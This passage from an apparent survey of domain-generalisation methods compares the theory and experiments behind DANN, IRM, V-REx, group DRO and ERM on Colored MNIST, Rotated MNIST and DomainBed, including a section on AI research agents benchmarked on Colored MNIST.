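Their second finding, that DANN can shrink the reference set, weakens the case for using it. The set's size depends on the differences between the training domains, so removing those differences can leave the new domain outside the set. Suppose the largest divergence between training domains falls from 1.2 to 0.2, which lowers the last term of the bound by 0.5. If the distance from the new domain to the reference set rises from 0.2 to 0.6, that adds 0.2, and the bound still improves by 0.3. If the distance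 rises to 1.4, that adds 0.6, and the bound gets worse by 0.1. Sicilia and colleagues therefore propose a version of DANN that also tries to keep the training domains diverse throughout training.

In April 2026 the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a bound that separates these two effects. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, divide features into three groups:

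| Feature group | Across the training domains | In new domains | What reduces the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-invariant | Same distribution | Same distribution | No remedy needed |
| Spurious invariant | Same distribution | Different in at least one | More varied training domains |
| Domain-variant | Different distributions | Any | Alignment |

One upper bound on the risk in a new domain includes the average training risk and any difference between the domains' labelling rules. Two further terms depend on domain-variant features, and perfect alignment removes both. Another term measures the classifier's reliance on spurious invariant features. Alignment does not address this reliance because those features already match across the training domains. Data augmentation, which alters training examples to imitate new domains, can reduce it only if it varies the spurious features. Varying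 other features can make the training domains less alike without any benefit.

The result assumes that the invariant features determine the label. Its bound can hold only if those features also have the same joint distribution in every domain, a condition the definitions leave out because they compare features one at a time. In the paper's example, the training data has black cats and white dogs, and the test data has white cats and black dogs. If cats and dogs are equally common, half the animals are black in both cases, so colour counts as domain-invariant even though its relation to the label has reversed.

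Wang, Bai and colleagues tested the role of diversity using MixStyle, which mixes the visual styles of training images to imitate additional domains. Average accuracy on PACS was 75.1% with three real domains, 77.0% with one imitated domain added and 79.3% with three added. The gains on OfficeHome were smaller, with accuracy rising from 61.9% to 62.0% and then 62.8%. These results support the value of diversity, but they do not show that alignment beats ERM.

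### How many domains IRM needs

The earlier example of two spurious features that cancel each other's changes extends to any number of features. Suppose there are $s$ spurious features whose averages in domain $e$ are the vector $\mu_e$ for positive examples and $-\mu_e$ for negative ones, with the same noise and class proportions everywhere. A weighted sum of the features with weights $b$ has the same relation to the label in every training domain if

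$$b\cdot\mu_1=b\cdot\mu_2=\dots=b\cdot\mu_m=c.$$

This is a system of $m$ equations in $s$ unknown weights. If the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, which requires $m\le s$, it has a solution for any $c$, including values that make the sum a strong predictor. This sum counts as invariant under both IRM and V-REx. If its noise is independent of the truly stable features, using it alongside them also lowers the training risk, so a predictor that uses it scores better on both objectives. With more domains than spurious features, the equations usually have no solution except $b=0$.

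In the earlier example, the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the plain sum of the two features was 4 in both domains. A third domain with averages (2, 3) breaks this pattern, because a weighted sum that matches across the first two domains must weight the features equally, and the plain sum in the third is 5. A third domain with averages (2, 2) would not help, because the sum is still 4. An additional domain therefore helps only if it differs from the others in a new way.

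*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, establishes this threshold for linear models. An image may have thousands of spurious features, whereas the hospital studies and benchmarks described so far have only a few training domains. The same paper shows that with nonlinear features, IRM can fail badly unless the test data resemble the training data. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) likewise argues that guarantees requiring "sufficient and diverse training domains" are weak because the requirement is impractical. According to its analysis, exposing a model to every transformation that leaves the label unchanged would be as good as having enough domains, but a user would need to know those transformations.

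More domains do not help V-REx if the best possible risk differs between them. In the earlier regression example with unequal label noise, a strong V-REx penalty made the model worse than ERM in a new domain where the effect $X_2$ was much noisier. The penalised model had a risk of 10 there. ERM on the same two training domains gives a weight of 0.4 to the cause and 0.6 to the effect, and its risk in the new domain is about 3.8 if the label noise has a variance of 1.

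### Equal risks on graphs

Links between examples add another difficulty. In a citation network, a paper's subject may depend on its own text, the papers it cites and the papers those cite. A graph neural network predicts the label of each node, here a paper, by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. It has to learn both which features to use and how many links away to look.

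Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, analysed a linear model in which stable features $X_1$ cause the label and the label causes spurious features $X_2$. Without links, the model is

$$Y=X_1+\text{noise},\qquad X_2=Y+\text{noise}+\varepsilon_e,$$

where $\varepsilon_e$ depends on the domain. They proved that both V-REx and the practical version of IRM can learn to use only $X_1$ here. In the graph version, $Y$ depends on the values of $X_1$ up to $k$ links away. The two objectives then have several solutions, and some of them give weight to $X_2$.

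This is because equal risks do not determine how many links away the network should take information from. If it uses the wrong distance, the best weight on $X_1$ depends on how the nodes in each domain are connected, so a model that uses only $X_1$ no longer satisfies IRM's condition. The penalties are not enough to determine the right distance. The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but it does not show that training always reaches one.

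Matching the representations of nodes with the same label across domains recovers the right solution in this model if the causal pattern is the same in every domain. Class-conditional DANN uses a similar idea. The practical differences were small in tests with concept shift on four graph datasets, where average accuracy was 59.6% for ERM, 59.8% for V-REx and 60.9% for class-conditional matching.

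### How the penalties act on a small spurious weight

Even with enough domains, the form of a penalty affects whether it can remove a spurious feature. Wang, He and Cui, whose predictions about V-REx and group DRO appeared earlier, studied the final state of training when the spurious feature has only a small influence. In their simplest model, a feature's coefficient $b$ is the product of two parameters, as in a small two-layer network. Its final size is

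$$|b|=\frac{\max\big(0,\;|a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{q+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the feature's relation to the label, $\gamma$ is the feature's sensitivity to the domain, $\mu$ is the ordinary weight decay and $q$ is the curvature of the loss. The penalty with strength $\lambda_2$ acts on an underlying parameter, while the penalty with strength $\lambda_4$ acts on the coefficient itself.

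With $a=0.5$, $\mu=0.1$, $q=1$, $\gamma=1$ and no penalty, the spurious feature has a coefficient of 0.4. Setting $\lambda_4=9$ reduces it to 0.04, but no finite $\lambda_4$ makes it zero. Setting $\lambda_2=2.4$ does. A more stable feature, with $\gamma=0.1$ and the other values unchanged, still has a coefficient of 0.32 at $\lambda_2=2.4$ and reaches zero only at $\lambda_2=24$. Any $\lambda_2$ between 2.4 and 24 therefore removes the spurious feature and keeps the stable one.

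Matching the means of the features with MMD behaves like the $\lambda_2$ penalty, and so does CORAL when it matches both means and covariances. V-REx and Fishr behave mainly like the $\lambda_4$ penalty. For V-REx, differences in risk are proportional to a small coefficient $b$, so their variance is proportional to $b^2$. Because $b$ is a product of two small parameters, the penalty is of fourth order in them, which makes it too weak to stop a network from starting to learn a spurious feature. It acts mainly once the network has learned the feature.

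IRM also begins with a fourth-order effect, but its higher-order terms have opposite signs. As the penalty gets stronger, the model's reliance on the spurious feature can fall, rise again and then drop sharply. DANN's effect depends on the current state of the features and domain classifier, and its results in the experiments were unstable and varied with the random starting point.

In theory, MLDG's reward for agreeing gradients suppresses some features at small strengths but can favour others, and at large strengths it makes training unstable. This fits the earlier calculation in which MLDG initially encourages the use of colour in Colored MNIST. The analysis therefore gives no general reason to expect MLDG to remove spurious features.

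These predictions describe simple models near the point where a feature's influence vanishes. Choosing the right penalty also requires knowing how sensitive each feature is to a change of domain, which a finite number of training domains does not determine without further assumptions.

### ERM when domains come from a common distribution

The results for ERM usually assume instead that training and future domains are independent random draws from the same distribution over domains, much as ordinary learning theory treats examples. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) allows the individual domains to differ by covariate shift, concept shift or both, and bounds the average risk over future domains, $R_{\text{new}}$.

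The bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Let $\mathfrak{R}_k$ be this complexity with $k$ data points. For $n$ training domains with $m$ examples each, and losses between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the predictions, every model $f$ in the class satisfies

$$R_{\text{new}}(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\mathfrak{R}_{mn}+2\mathfrak{R}_n+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

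with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where $\hat R(f)$ is the average training loss.

Two of the terms depend only on the number of domains, so adding patients from the same hospitals cannot reduce them. With three domains and $\delta=0.05$, the last term alone is 2.35, although a risk cannot exceed 1. About 1,660 domains are needed to bring that term below 0.1. Like the Ben-David bound for large networks, the formula helps identify which factors matter but does not give a useful numerical guarantee for small benchmarks.

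The complexity terms favour simpler models than one would choose if the new data came from the training domains. Li, Gouk and Hospedales therefore recommend ERM with stronger regularisation, such as a tighter limit on the size of the weights. They also prove that the gap between ERM and the best model in the class shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt{mn}$ for typical model classes. They argue that a method presented as better than ERM should either be proven to learn faster or make assumptions that allow it to extrapolate.

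The same framework offers a possible argument for V-REx. With probability at least $1-\kappa$, a randomly drawn domain has a risk of at most

$$R_{\text{new}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R_e(f)\big)}.$$

If a model has an average risk of 0.10 and its risks have a standard deviation of 0.05, at least 90% of domains have a risk of 0.25 or less. Lowering the standard deviation to 0.01 reduces this limit to 0.13. But V-REx can lower the variance only across the training domains, and Li, Gouk and Hospedales point out that this need not lower it across all domains. With three training domains, the estimate of the variance is very uncertain.

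Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give invariance a larger role in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*. They object that earlier bounds ignore how far apart the domains are. They measure the distance between two domains by how much probability mass must move, and how far, to make one distribution match the other. Their bound depends on the curvature of the space of distributions under this distance and on how close the domains are to their common average.

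This closeness is $1/\sqrt{C-1}$, where $C$ measures how concentrated the most unusual domain is relative to the average. If that domain is spread evenly over half of the average distribution, $C$ is 2 and the closeness is 1. If it covers only a tenth, $C$ is 10 and the closeness falls to one third. The result supports learning representations that bring domains together, but $C$ also depends on future target domains, so aligning the training domains does not guarantee an improvement.

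In 2021, Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed a repeated, worst-case version of the problem. In each round, an opponent chooses a new domain and the learner has to produce a new model. No strategy has a fundamentally better worst-case guarantee in this game than ERM. As Li, Gouk and Hospedales note, this result assumes that every domain supplies unlimited data and that the opponent can choose only mixtures of a fixed set of domains. The guarantee also covers many rounds together, so group DRO can still have the lowest risk on the single worst mixture.

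### How many domains and examples any method needs

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) studies how many randomly drawn domains a learner needs to do well on nearly all others. The answer depends on what the paper calls the domain shattering dimension, which is roughly the largest number of domains on which the available classifiers can succeed and fail in every possible combination. It plays the same role for domains as the VC dimension does for individual examples.

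In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues drop the assumption that domains are drawn at random and let an opponent choose both the $k$ training domains and the new one. They assume only that some classifier in the class has an error of at most $\alpha$ in every training domain. They then keep all classifiers whose error in each of those domains is at most $\beta$, which is slightly higher than $\alpha$. The learner must do about as well in the new domain as the worst remaining classifier.

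This standard is low because the training errors alone give no reason to prefer one remaining classifier to another. In Colored MNIST, a limit of 25% keeps both the colour rule and the shape rule. The colour rule is wrong 90% of the time in the test domain, so the guarantee is almost worthless there. REx can do better only because it also assumes that equal risks indicate a stable relation.

For classes with VC dimension $d$, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of labelled training examples needed in the worst case is proportional to

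$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,k\,d.$$

If the remaining classifiers may also fail on a fraction $\gamma$ of the training domains, $1/\gamma$ replaces $k$. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.10$, $d=100$ and 1,000 training domains, the formula gives 4 million examples for the strict standard and 400,000 if the classifiers may fail on 1% of the domains. The formula omits constants, so only the tenfold difference is meaningful. This reduction requires many domains, because 1% of fewer than 100 domains is less than one domain.

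The lower bounds apply to every learning method, including DANN, MLDG and REx, even if some classifier is perfect in the new domain. In the worst case, labelled examples from the new domain do not help until there are almost enough to train on that domain alone. When the domains are random draws, the relaxed standard makes the total number of labelled examples independent of the number of domains. The learner must still observe enough different domains, and the number needed grows with the domain shattering dimension.

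### Causal knowledge with few target labels

The worst case can be too pessimistic if the user knows something about causes. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study linear regression with many source examples and $n_Q$ labelled target examples. Their setting is domain adaptation, but their results show what causal knowledge can add when data are limited.

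In one example, a model predicts skin cancer in a new patient population. One candidate model uses only the causes of the disease, and another adds a symptom whose relation to the disease may differ between the source and target populations. The second model is better if that relation stays the same. Source data cannot show whether it does, so the learner has to use the target examples to choose between the models.

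The number of target examples needed to choose between the candidates depends on the margin $\Delta$, the difference between their risks in the target domain. With a fixed number of candidates, about $1/\Delta$ target examples are enough if source data are plentiful and the inputs do not shift too much. For a margin of 0.05, that is on the order of 20 examples, whereas simple cross-validation can need around $1/\Delta^2$, or 400. Kostin and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably do better than $1/\Delta$, even with two candidates and unlimited source data.

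When the margins are large enough, causal knowledge can reduce the number of labelled target examples needed to reach an excess risk of $\epsilon$ from proportional to $p/\epsilon$ to proportional to $p$, where $p$ is the number of input features. Large shifts in the causal mechanisms create large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the domains differ strongly.

In domain generalisation, there are no target examples to make this choice. Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariant predictors often perform worse than ERM in realistic tests: the training domains usually do not reveal which features are invariant, and the invariant features may predict the label only weakly in the new domain.

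### Conditions for an advantage over ERM

The table compares the methods with ERM on the new domain, assuming enough data and successful optimisation. The conditions for V-REx and group DRO draw on results from earlier sections.

| Method | Proved advantage | Proved disadvantage | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | None in the results above; the error bound improves if the new domain stays close to the training domains and one classifier can still fit them all | Label proportions differ, matching is complete, and one classifier on the original inputs could be right everywhere | The new domain differs in features that were constant in training |
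| MLDG | None in the results above | None in the results above | The reward for agreement can suppress or favour a spurious feature |
| V-REx | Linear causal model, equally noisy labels, enough different interventions, and a new domain that changes the spurious relations strongly | Label noise differs between training domains and an effect of the label becomes less reliable | Graph data, where some solutions use spurious features |
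| IRM | Linear model, more sufficiently different domains than spurious features, and a spurious relation that reverses | The new domain resembles the training domains, so a discarded spurious feature would have helped | Too few domains, or nonlinear features |
| Group DRO | The new domain is the worst mixture of the training domains | The new domain has the same mixture as the pooled training data, and the two methods choose different models | The new domain lies outside all mixtures |

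## Experiments on artificial shifts where the right answer is known

In an artificial dataset, researchers choose which feature is spurious and how its relation to the label changes in the test domain, so they can check directly whether a method stops using that feature. With real X-rays, nobody knows the best possible score at a new hospital, and a higher score could have many causes. But because researchers choose the shift in an artificial dataset, success on Colored MNIST does not show that hospitals differ in the way its domains do.

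In the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so a model that follows colour scores 10%. A model that always gives the same answer scores about 50%, and one that recognises shape perfectly scores 75%. A model that answers the opposite of what colour suggests scores 90%, although it has learned nothing about digits. A rise from 10% to 50% therefore need not mean that a model uses shape, and a score well above 75% suggests that it uses colour in reverse.

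### V-REx and IRM on the reversed domain

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues trained models on two domains where colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time, and tested them on a domain where the correlation between colour and label is reversed.

| Method | Training accuracy | Accuracy on the reversed domain |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% ± 0.9 |
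| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% ± 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% ± 4.6 |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| Greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% ± 0.4 |

V-REx, IRM and MM-REx all lost most of their reliance on colour, and the differences between them are too small to rank. Group DRO kept using colour, as the earlier analysis predicted. ERM and group DRO also memorised some training images, since their accuracy on the pooled training data exceeded 85%, the highest that any rule based on colour and shape can reach. V-REx did 2.8 points worse in the test domain than in training, compared with 0.5 points for the greyscale network, so it probably still relied on colour a little.

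Krueger and colleagues took their successful settings from the original IRM experiment, where they had been tuned on the test set, and replaced only the penalty. The scores therefore show that equalising risks can remove a spurious feature, but not that a user could find settings that do so without labelled test data.

Results in the same paper suggest how the penalty works. Within a few epochs, ERM reached about 85% accuracy in training and 15% in the test domain, but its accuracy on greyscale copies of the images kept rising. The network was still learning about shape, even though its predictions depended mostly on colour. A penalty introduced at this point can shift weight to the shape features already learned.

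### DANN and class-conditional DANN

Plain DANN does not push the network to remove colour, because red and green are about equally common in every domain. Class-conditional DANN does, because its domain classifier also receives the label, and among images with label 1, red makes up 80% in one training domain and 90% in the other. High digits make up 75% in both, so nothing pushes the network to remove shape. But the colour signal is weak, since a domain classifier given the label and colour can tell the two training domains apart only 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It could tell the second training domain from the reversed test domain 90% of the time. Features can therefore look almost invariant in training and still change greatly in the test domain. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found a similar problem in most methods, which fail on Colored MNIST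 because they reach domain-invariance only on the training domains.

DomainBed tests these predictions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained each method with 20 random settings for a fixed number of steps. For oracle selection, they chose the setting with the highest accuracy on a validation sample from the test domain. Their first edition did not include V-REx, but Ramé and colleagues list later DomainBed results that do.

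| Method | First edition, average of three test domains | Later results, average of three test domains | Later results, reversed domain only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5% | 57.8% | 28.7% |
| DANN | 58.3% | 57.0% | 24.9% |
| Class-conditional DANN | 62.0% | 59.5% | 33.8% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 67.7% | 58.5% |
| V-REx | – | 67.0% | 55.2% |
| Fishr | – | 68.8% | 58.9% |
| MLDG | 58.4% | – | – |
| Group DRO | 61.2% | – | – |
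| CORAL | 57.6% | – | – |
| MMD | 63.4% | – | – |

The averages are not comparable with the 68.7% and 66.9% above, which come from the reversed domain alone. DomainBed holds out each of the three domains in turn, and two of the three tests are easy. When the 90% domain is held out, colour agrees with the label on only 45% of the training images, which come from the 80% and reversed domains. When the 80% domain is held out, colour agrees on 50%. In both cases shape predicts the label much better than colour does, so even ERM learns to use it, and all the methods in the later results score about 72–74%. Because the average covers all three tests, a gain of 30 points on the reversed domain raises it by only 10.

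As predicted, DANN did no better than ERM. Class-conditional DANN scored 5 points more than ERM on the reversed domain in the later results, with a standard error of 6.4. In the first edition it scored 40.5%, against 30.0% for ERM. Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but neither score is evidence that the network learned to rely on shape, because a network that always gave the same answer would score higher. Oracle selection favours any setting that makes the network worse at using colour, even if it also makes the network worse at using everything else. This may also explain the gain from MMD, which matches overall feature distributions and so should be no more likely than DANN to remove colour.

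Only IRM, V-REx and Fishr scored above 50% on the reversed domain, and V-REx did so by little more than one standard error. MLDG's average was within 0.1 points of ERM's. This fits the earlier calculation, in which MLDG initially encourages the use of colour.

V-REx scored 13.5 points less here than in the original experiment. One likely reason is batch size, the number of images used in each training step. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that the original IRM experiment used batches of 25,000 images, while DomainBed uses fewer than 512, and that the smaller batches make it much harder to learn what is invariant. The colour rule's error rate differs by 0.1 between the two training domains. With 64 images from each domain, the measured difference has a standard deviation of about 0.06 from chance alone, compared with 0.003 for 25,000 images. This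 noise also leads to a penalty on the shape rule, even though its true risks are equal in the two domains. The other likely reason is that DomainBed tries only 20 random settings. If selection uses only training-domain data, all six methods in the later results score about 10% on the reversed domain.

### Adding covariate shift to Colored MNIST

To compare REx and IRM when covariate shift and concept shift occur together, Krueger and colleagues kept the changing relation between colour and label and added one of three imbalances between the training domains:

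1. The share of low digits (0–4) differs, which also changes the label proportions.
2. The digits 0 and 5 are absent, and the share of the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7 differs.
3. Red and green each come in two versions, and the share of each version differs.

The parameter $p$ controls the imbalance. At $p=0$ the domains do not overlap in the imbalanced feature, so one domain might contain only low digits and the other only high ones. With the settings from the original IRM experiment, V-REx did better than IRM in all three versions, over three runs each.

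These settings might have suited REx better than IRM, so the researchers also drew 340 random combinations of settings for each value of $p$ and counted how often each method scored above 50% on the reversed domain. IRM never did when the imbalance was strong. REx did in 4.4% of trials with the first imbalance and 23.7% with the second, both at $p=0.1$, and in 2.0% with the third at $p=0.2$.

REx can therefore solve problems on which IRM fails, but it too fails in most settings. At high values of $p$, it also succeeded less often than IRM because it more often learned a rule such as "not colour". The researchers identified these cases by a test accuracy higher than the training accuracy and did not count them as successes.

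### Rotated MNIST

Rotated MNIST contains the same digits at six angles, from 0° to 75° in steps of 15°, and each angle is a domain. Rotation changes the image but not its label, so this is mainly covariate shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not let any method add rotated copies of the training images, because that would have used knowledge of the answer.

Under oracle selection, all nine methods in the first edition of DomainBed averaged between 97.8% and 98.2%, with ERM at 98.1%. When selection used the training domains, ERM's accuracy was about 99% at each of the four middle angles, but 95.6% at 0° and 96.7% at 75°. The two end angles are harder because they lie outside the range of the training angles. Even at these angles, other methods have little room to improve on ERM.

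ERM succeeds partly because it has plenty of data. Earlier versions of the dataset rotated the same 1,000 digits for every domain, whereas DomainBed divides all the MNIST digits among the domains, so no digit appears in both training and test data. The best earlier result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list is 97.2%, from a method designed for domain generalisation.

### Linear models with unequal noise

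The earlier regression example implied that REx would fail when the label noise differs between domains. Krueger and colleagues tested this on the original IRM paper's linear problems, in which some inputs cause the label and others are its effects. The correct solution gives the causes their true weights and the effects a weight of zero. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated weights over seven runs. The last column uses the noise correction described earlier, which subtracts the label's variance from each risk.

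| What differs between domains | Weights | IRM | REx | REx with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the effects | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| Noise in the effects, with hidden variables | Causes | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.915 |
| | Effects | 0.006 | 0.004 | 1.113 |
| Noise in the label | Causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| | Effects | 0.103 | 19.152 | 1.036 |

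REx and IRM both found nearly the right weights when the label was equally noisy in every environment, even with hidden variables that influence both inputs and label. When the label noise differed between environments, IRM's errors stayed small, but REx put large weights on the effects of the label. The one-variable case helps explain why these weights were large. If an effect equals $w$ times the label plus noise, the REx solution gives it a weight of $1/w$, which is large when the effect is weak.

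Other versions of the problem scramble the inputs so that each input mixes causes and effects. In these versions, REx's error on the causal weights was 0.007 with equal label noise and 7.765 with unequal label noise. IRM's errors were 0.001 and 0.039.

### Control tasks with a misleading copy

The control tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that a program learns to move. Krueger and colleagues replaced the exact state of the body, $s$, with the observation

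$$o=(s+\varepsilon,\;\eta s'),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise and $s'$ is a noise-free copy of one or two of the numbers in $s$. The scale $\eta$ is 1 in the first training domain, 2 in the second and 3 in the test domain. As well as learning to act, the program learned to predict its next three rewards. The copy is useful for this because it has no noise, but its meaning changes with the scale.

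REx outperformed IRM and ERM on the two reported tasks, making a figure walk and spinning an object with a finger, over ten runs each. The researchers had tuned the strength and timing of the penalties on a third task, swinging up a pole on a cart, so these results are better evidence than the Colored MNIST scores that REx can work without tuning on the task being tested.

The reason REx worked is less clear. Suppose a linear model has to recover a single state variable with variance 1, and the noise in its reading has variance 0.1. Ideally, the copy would get no weight.

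| Solution | Weight on noisy reading | Weight on copy | Squared error at $\eta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Lowest risk with equal risks | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Noisy reading only | 0.91 | 0 | 0.09 |

A model can have equal risks and still use the copy, because it can predict too low at $\eta=1$ and too high by the same amount at $\eta=2$. In this simple case REx would do worse than ERM, so its success in the control tasks must depend on something missing from the linear model.

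### Removing colour without test-domain data

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, reached 69.7% on the reversed domain and 71.2% on average without any test-domain data. They first train a network to identify the domain from an image's features and its label. On Colored MNIST, the feature that helps identify the domain is colour. They then pair each image with one that has similar domain-identifying features but a different label, such as a red image labelled 1 with a red image labelled 0. Colour no longer predicts the label in the paired data, so ordinary ERM learns shape. They pair the validation images in the same way so that model selection does not favour colour either.

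The method works if the features that help identify the domain, once the label is known, are spurious. Colored MNIST is constructed so that this is true. In hospital data, a genuine symptom of a disease could be more common among patients with that disease at one hospital than at another, and the method would then tend to reduce the model's reliance on it.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 still show that removing a model's reliance on colour is possible but unreliable. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports average accuracies on Colored MNIST, with oracle model selection, of 54.5% for ERM and 55.7% for CORAL. V-REx did better than the paper's own method, but its results varied more, with a reported spread of 4.6 points against 0.9. On Rotated MNIST, ERM scored 97.8% and CORAL 98.0%.

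*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) arranges the Colored MNIST training data as a sequence in which the relation between colour and label changes halfway through. It trains a network to produce features that hide this change from a distribution-shift detector. The trained network produced almost identical features for the same digit in red and in green, which suggests that it had learned to ignore colour.

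*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) compares the training-domain and test-domain risks of many checkpoints of its own method, CRO. When the reversed domain was held out, many checkpoints with a training risk of about 0.35–0.42 had a test risk of only 0.22–0.30. Others with the same training risk had very different test risks, so training risk alone was not enough to identify the checkpoints with low test risk.

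*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) combines the two MNIST datasets into Rotated-Colored MNIST, where each domain has its own combination of rotation angle and colour–label correlation. The 25% label noise remains. Some domains share an angle and differ only in the correlation, while others differ in angle too. Researchers can therefore add more varied training domains and see whether a method keeps using shape or discards too much information to align them all.

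### AI research agents on Colored MNIST

AI research agents are programs in which a language model proposes a change to code, runs the experiment and uses the result to decide what to try next. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, asked such agents to improve on ERM on Colored MNIST. In the February 2026 version, ERM scored 22.5%. The AI Scientist reached 50.36% with GPT-5 and 32.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1, also reached 50.36%. A third agent, AIDE, made no improvement with either of the two models it used.

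These scores are the best test results from three runs of up to 100 steps each, so they involve oracle selection. They are also not evidence that the agents found a way to use shape. A model that always gives the same answer scores about 50%, which could explain why two different agents reached exactly the same figure.

In the May 2026 version, Zou and colleagues compared six agents, all using GPT-5.4. The agents had access only to validation scores during their 100 steps. The researchers then evaluated the code with the best validation score once on separate test data. ERM's accuracy was 28.7%, and the table shows gains over ERM in percentage points.

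| Agent | Mean gain over three runs | Best gain | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 24.5 | 39.2 | 67.9% |
| OpenEvolve | 24.2 | 45.4 | 74.1% |
| AIDE | 23.1 | 43.8 | 72.5% |
| AIRA | 16.5 | 40.8 | 69.5% |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 38.8% |
| Autoresearch | 6.7 | 12.9 | 41.6% |

The best run came within a percentage point of 75%, the score a model would get by reading shape perfectly. Most runs did much worse. For example, OpenEvolve's other two runs gained only about 14 points on average, which left them below 50%.

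Zou and colleagues do not specify where the validation images came from. If they came from the training domains, the agents found a solution without seeing the reversal. But ERM's 28.7% equals its oracle-selected score on the reversed domain in the later DomainBed results, whereas selection on the training domains gives 10.0%. This suggests that the validation images came from the reversed domain, and that the agents could select solutions using data from the shift they had to overcome.

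## Comparisons on standard image benchmarks

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* notes that most of these methods beat ERM on toy problems such as Colored MNIST. The advantage largely disappears on ordinary photographs and drawings. The main evidence comes from DomainBed, the test suite in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with 13 other methods under the same conditions. On its five datasets of real images, MLDG's average accuracy was 0.3 percentage points higher than ERM's, while DANN's was 0.7 points lower and V-REx's was 1.4 points lower.

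### How DomainBed compares methods

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that the field had no common protocol for training and evaluation before DomainBed. Researchers used different networks, datasets and selection rules, and some papers did not explain how they had chosen their settings. A gap between two published scores could come from any of these differences.

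Besides Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, DomainBed contains these five datasets:

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photos, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, ordinary photos | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera traps for wild animals at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
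| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

On these datasets, every method fine-tunes the same ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. They also use the same data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips and recolours the training images and turns some of them grey.

1. Hide one domain, and split the images of every domain into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).
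2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of the penalty, and train a network with each on the large parts of the training domains.
3. Pick one of the 20 networks. In the results below, it is the one with the highest accuracy on the small parts of the training domains, a rule called training-domain validation.
4. Measure the accuracy of this network on the large part of the hidden domain.
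5. Do the same for every other domain, then repeat the whole study twice more with new random choices throughout.

For one method on PACS, this means training 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods for their first preprint in 2020. They trained 58,000 to compare 14 methods, including V-REx, for the 2021 conference version.

With the same number of trials, the search is more thorough for methods with fewer settings to tune. ERM has four on these datasets, while DANN has more than ten, including a separate learning rate, width and depth for its domain classifier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked whether 20 trials were enough by running 100 on PACS, but they reported this check only for ERM, whose average accuracy was 85.5% with 20 trials and 85.2% with 100. DANN might have gained more from a longer search.

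### Results on the five datasets

All figures in this table come from the conference edition and use training-domain validation. Each ± figure is a standard error over the three repetitions, and the last row is the unweighted average of the five datasets.

| Dataset | ERM | DANN | MLDG | V-REx | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 83.6 ± 0.4 | 84.9 ± 1.0 | 84.9 ± 0.6 | 86.2 ± 0.3 |
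| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 78.6 ± 0.4 | 77.2 ± 0.4 | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 78.8 ± 0.6 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 65.9 ± 0.6 | 66.8 ± 0.6 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 68.7 ± 0.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 46.7 ± 0.5 | 47.7 ± 0.9 | 46.4 ± 0.6 | 47.6 ± 1.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 38.3 ± 0.1 | 41.2 ± 0.1 | 33.6 ± 2.9 | 41.5 ± 0.1 |
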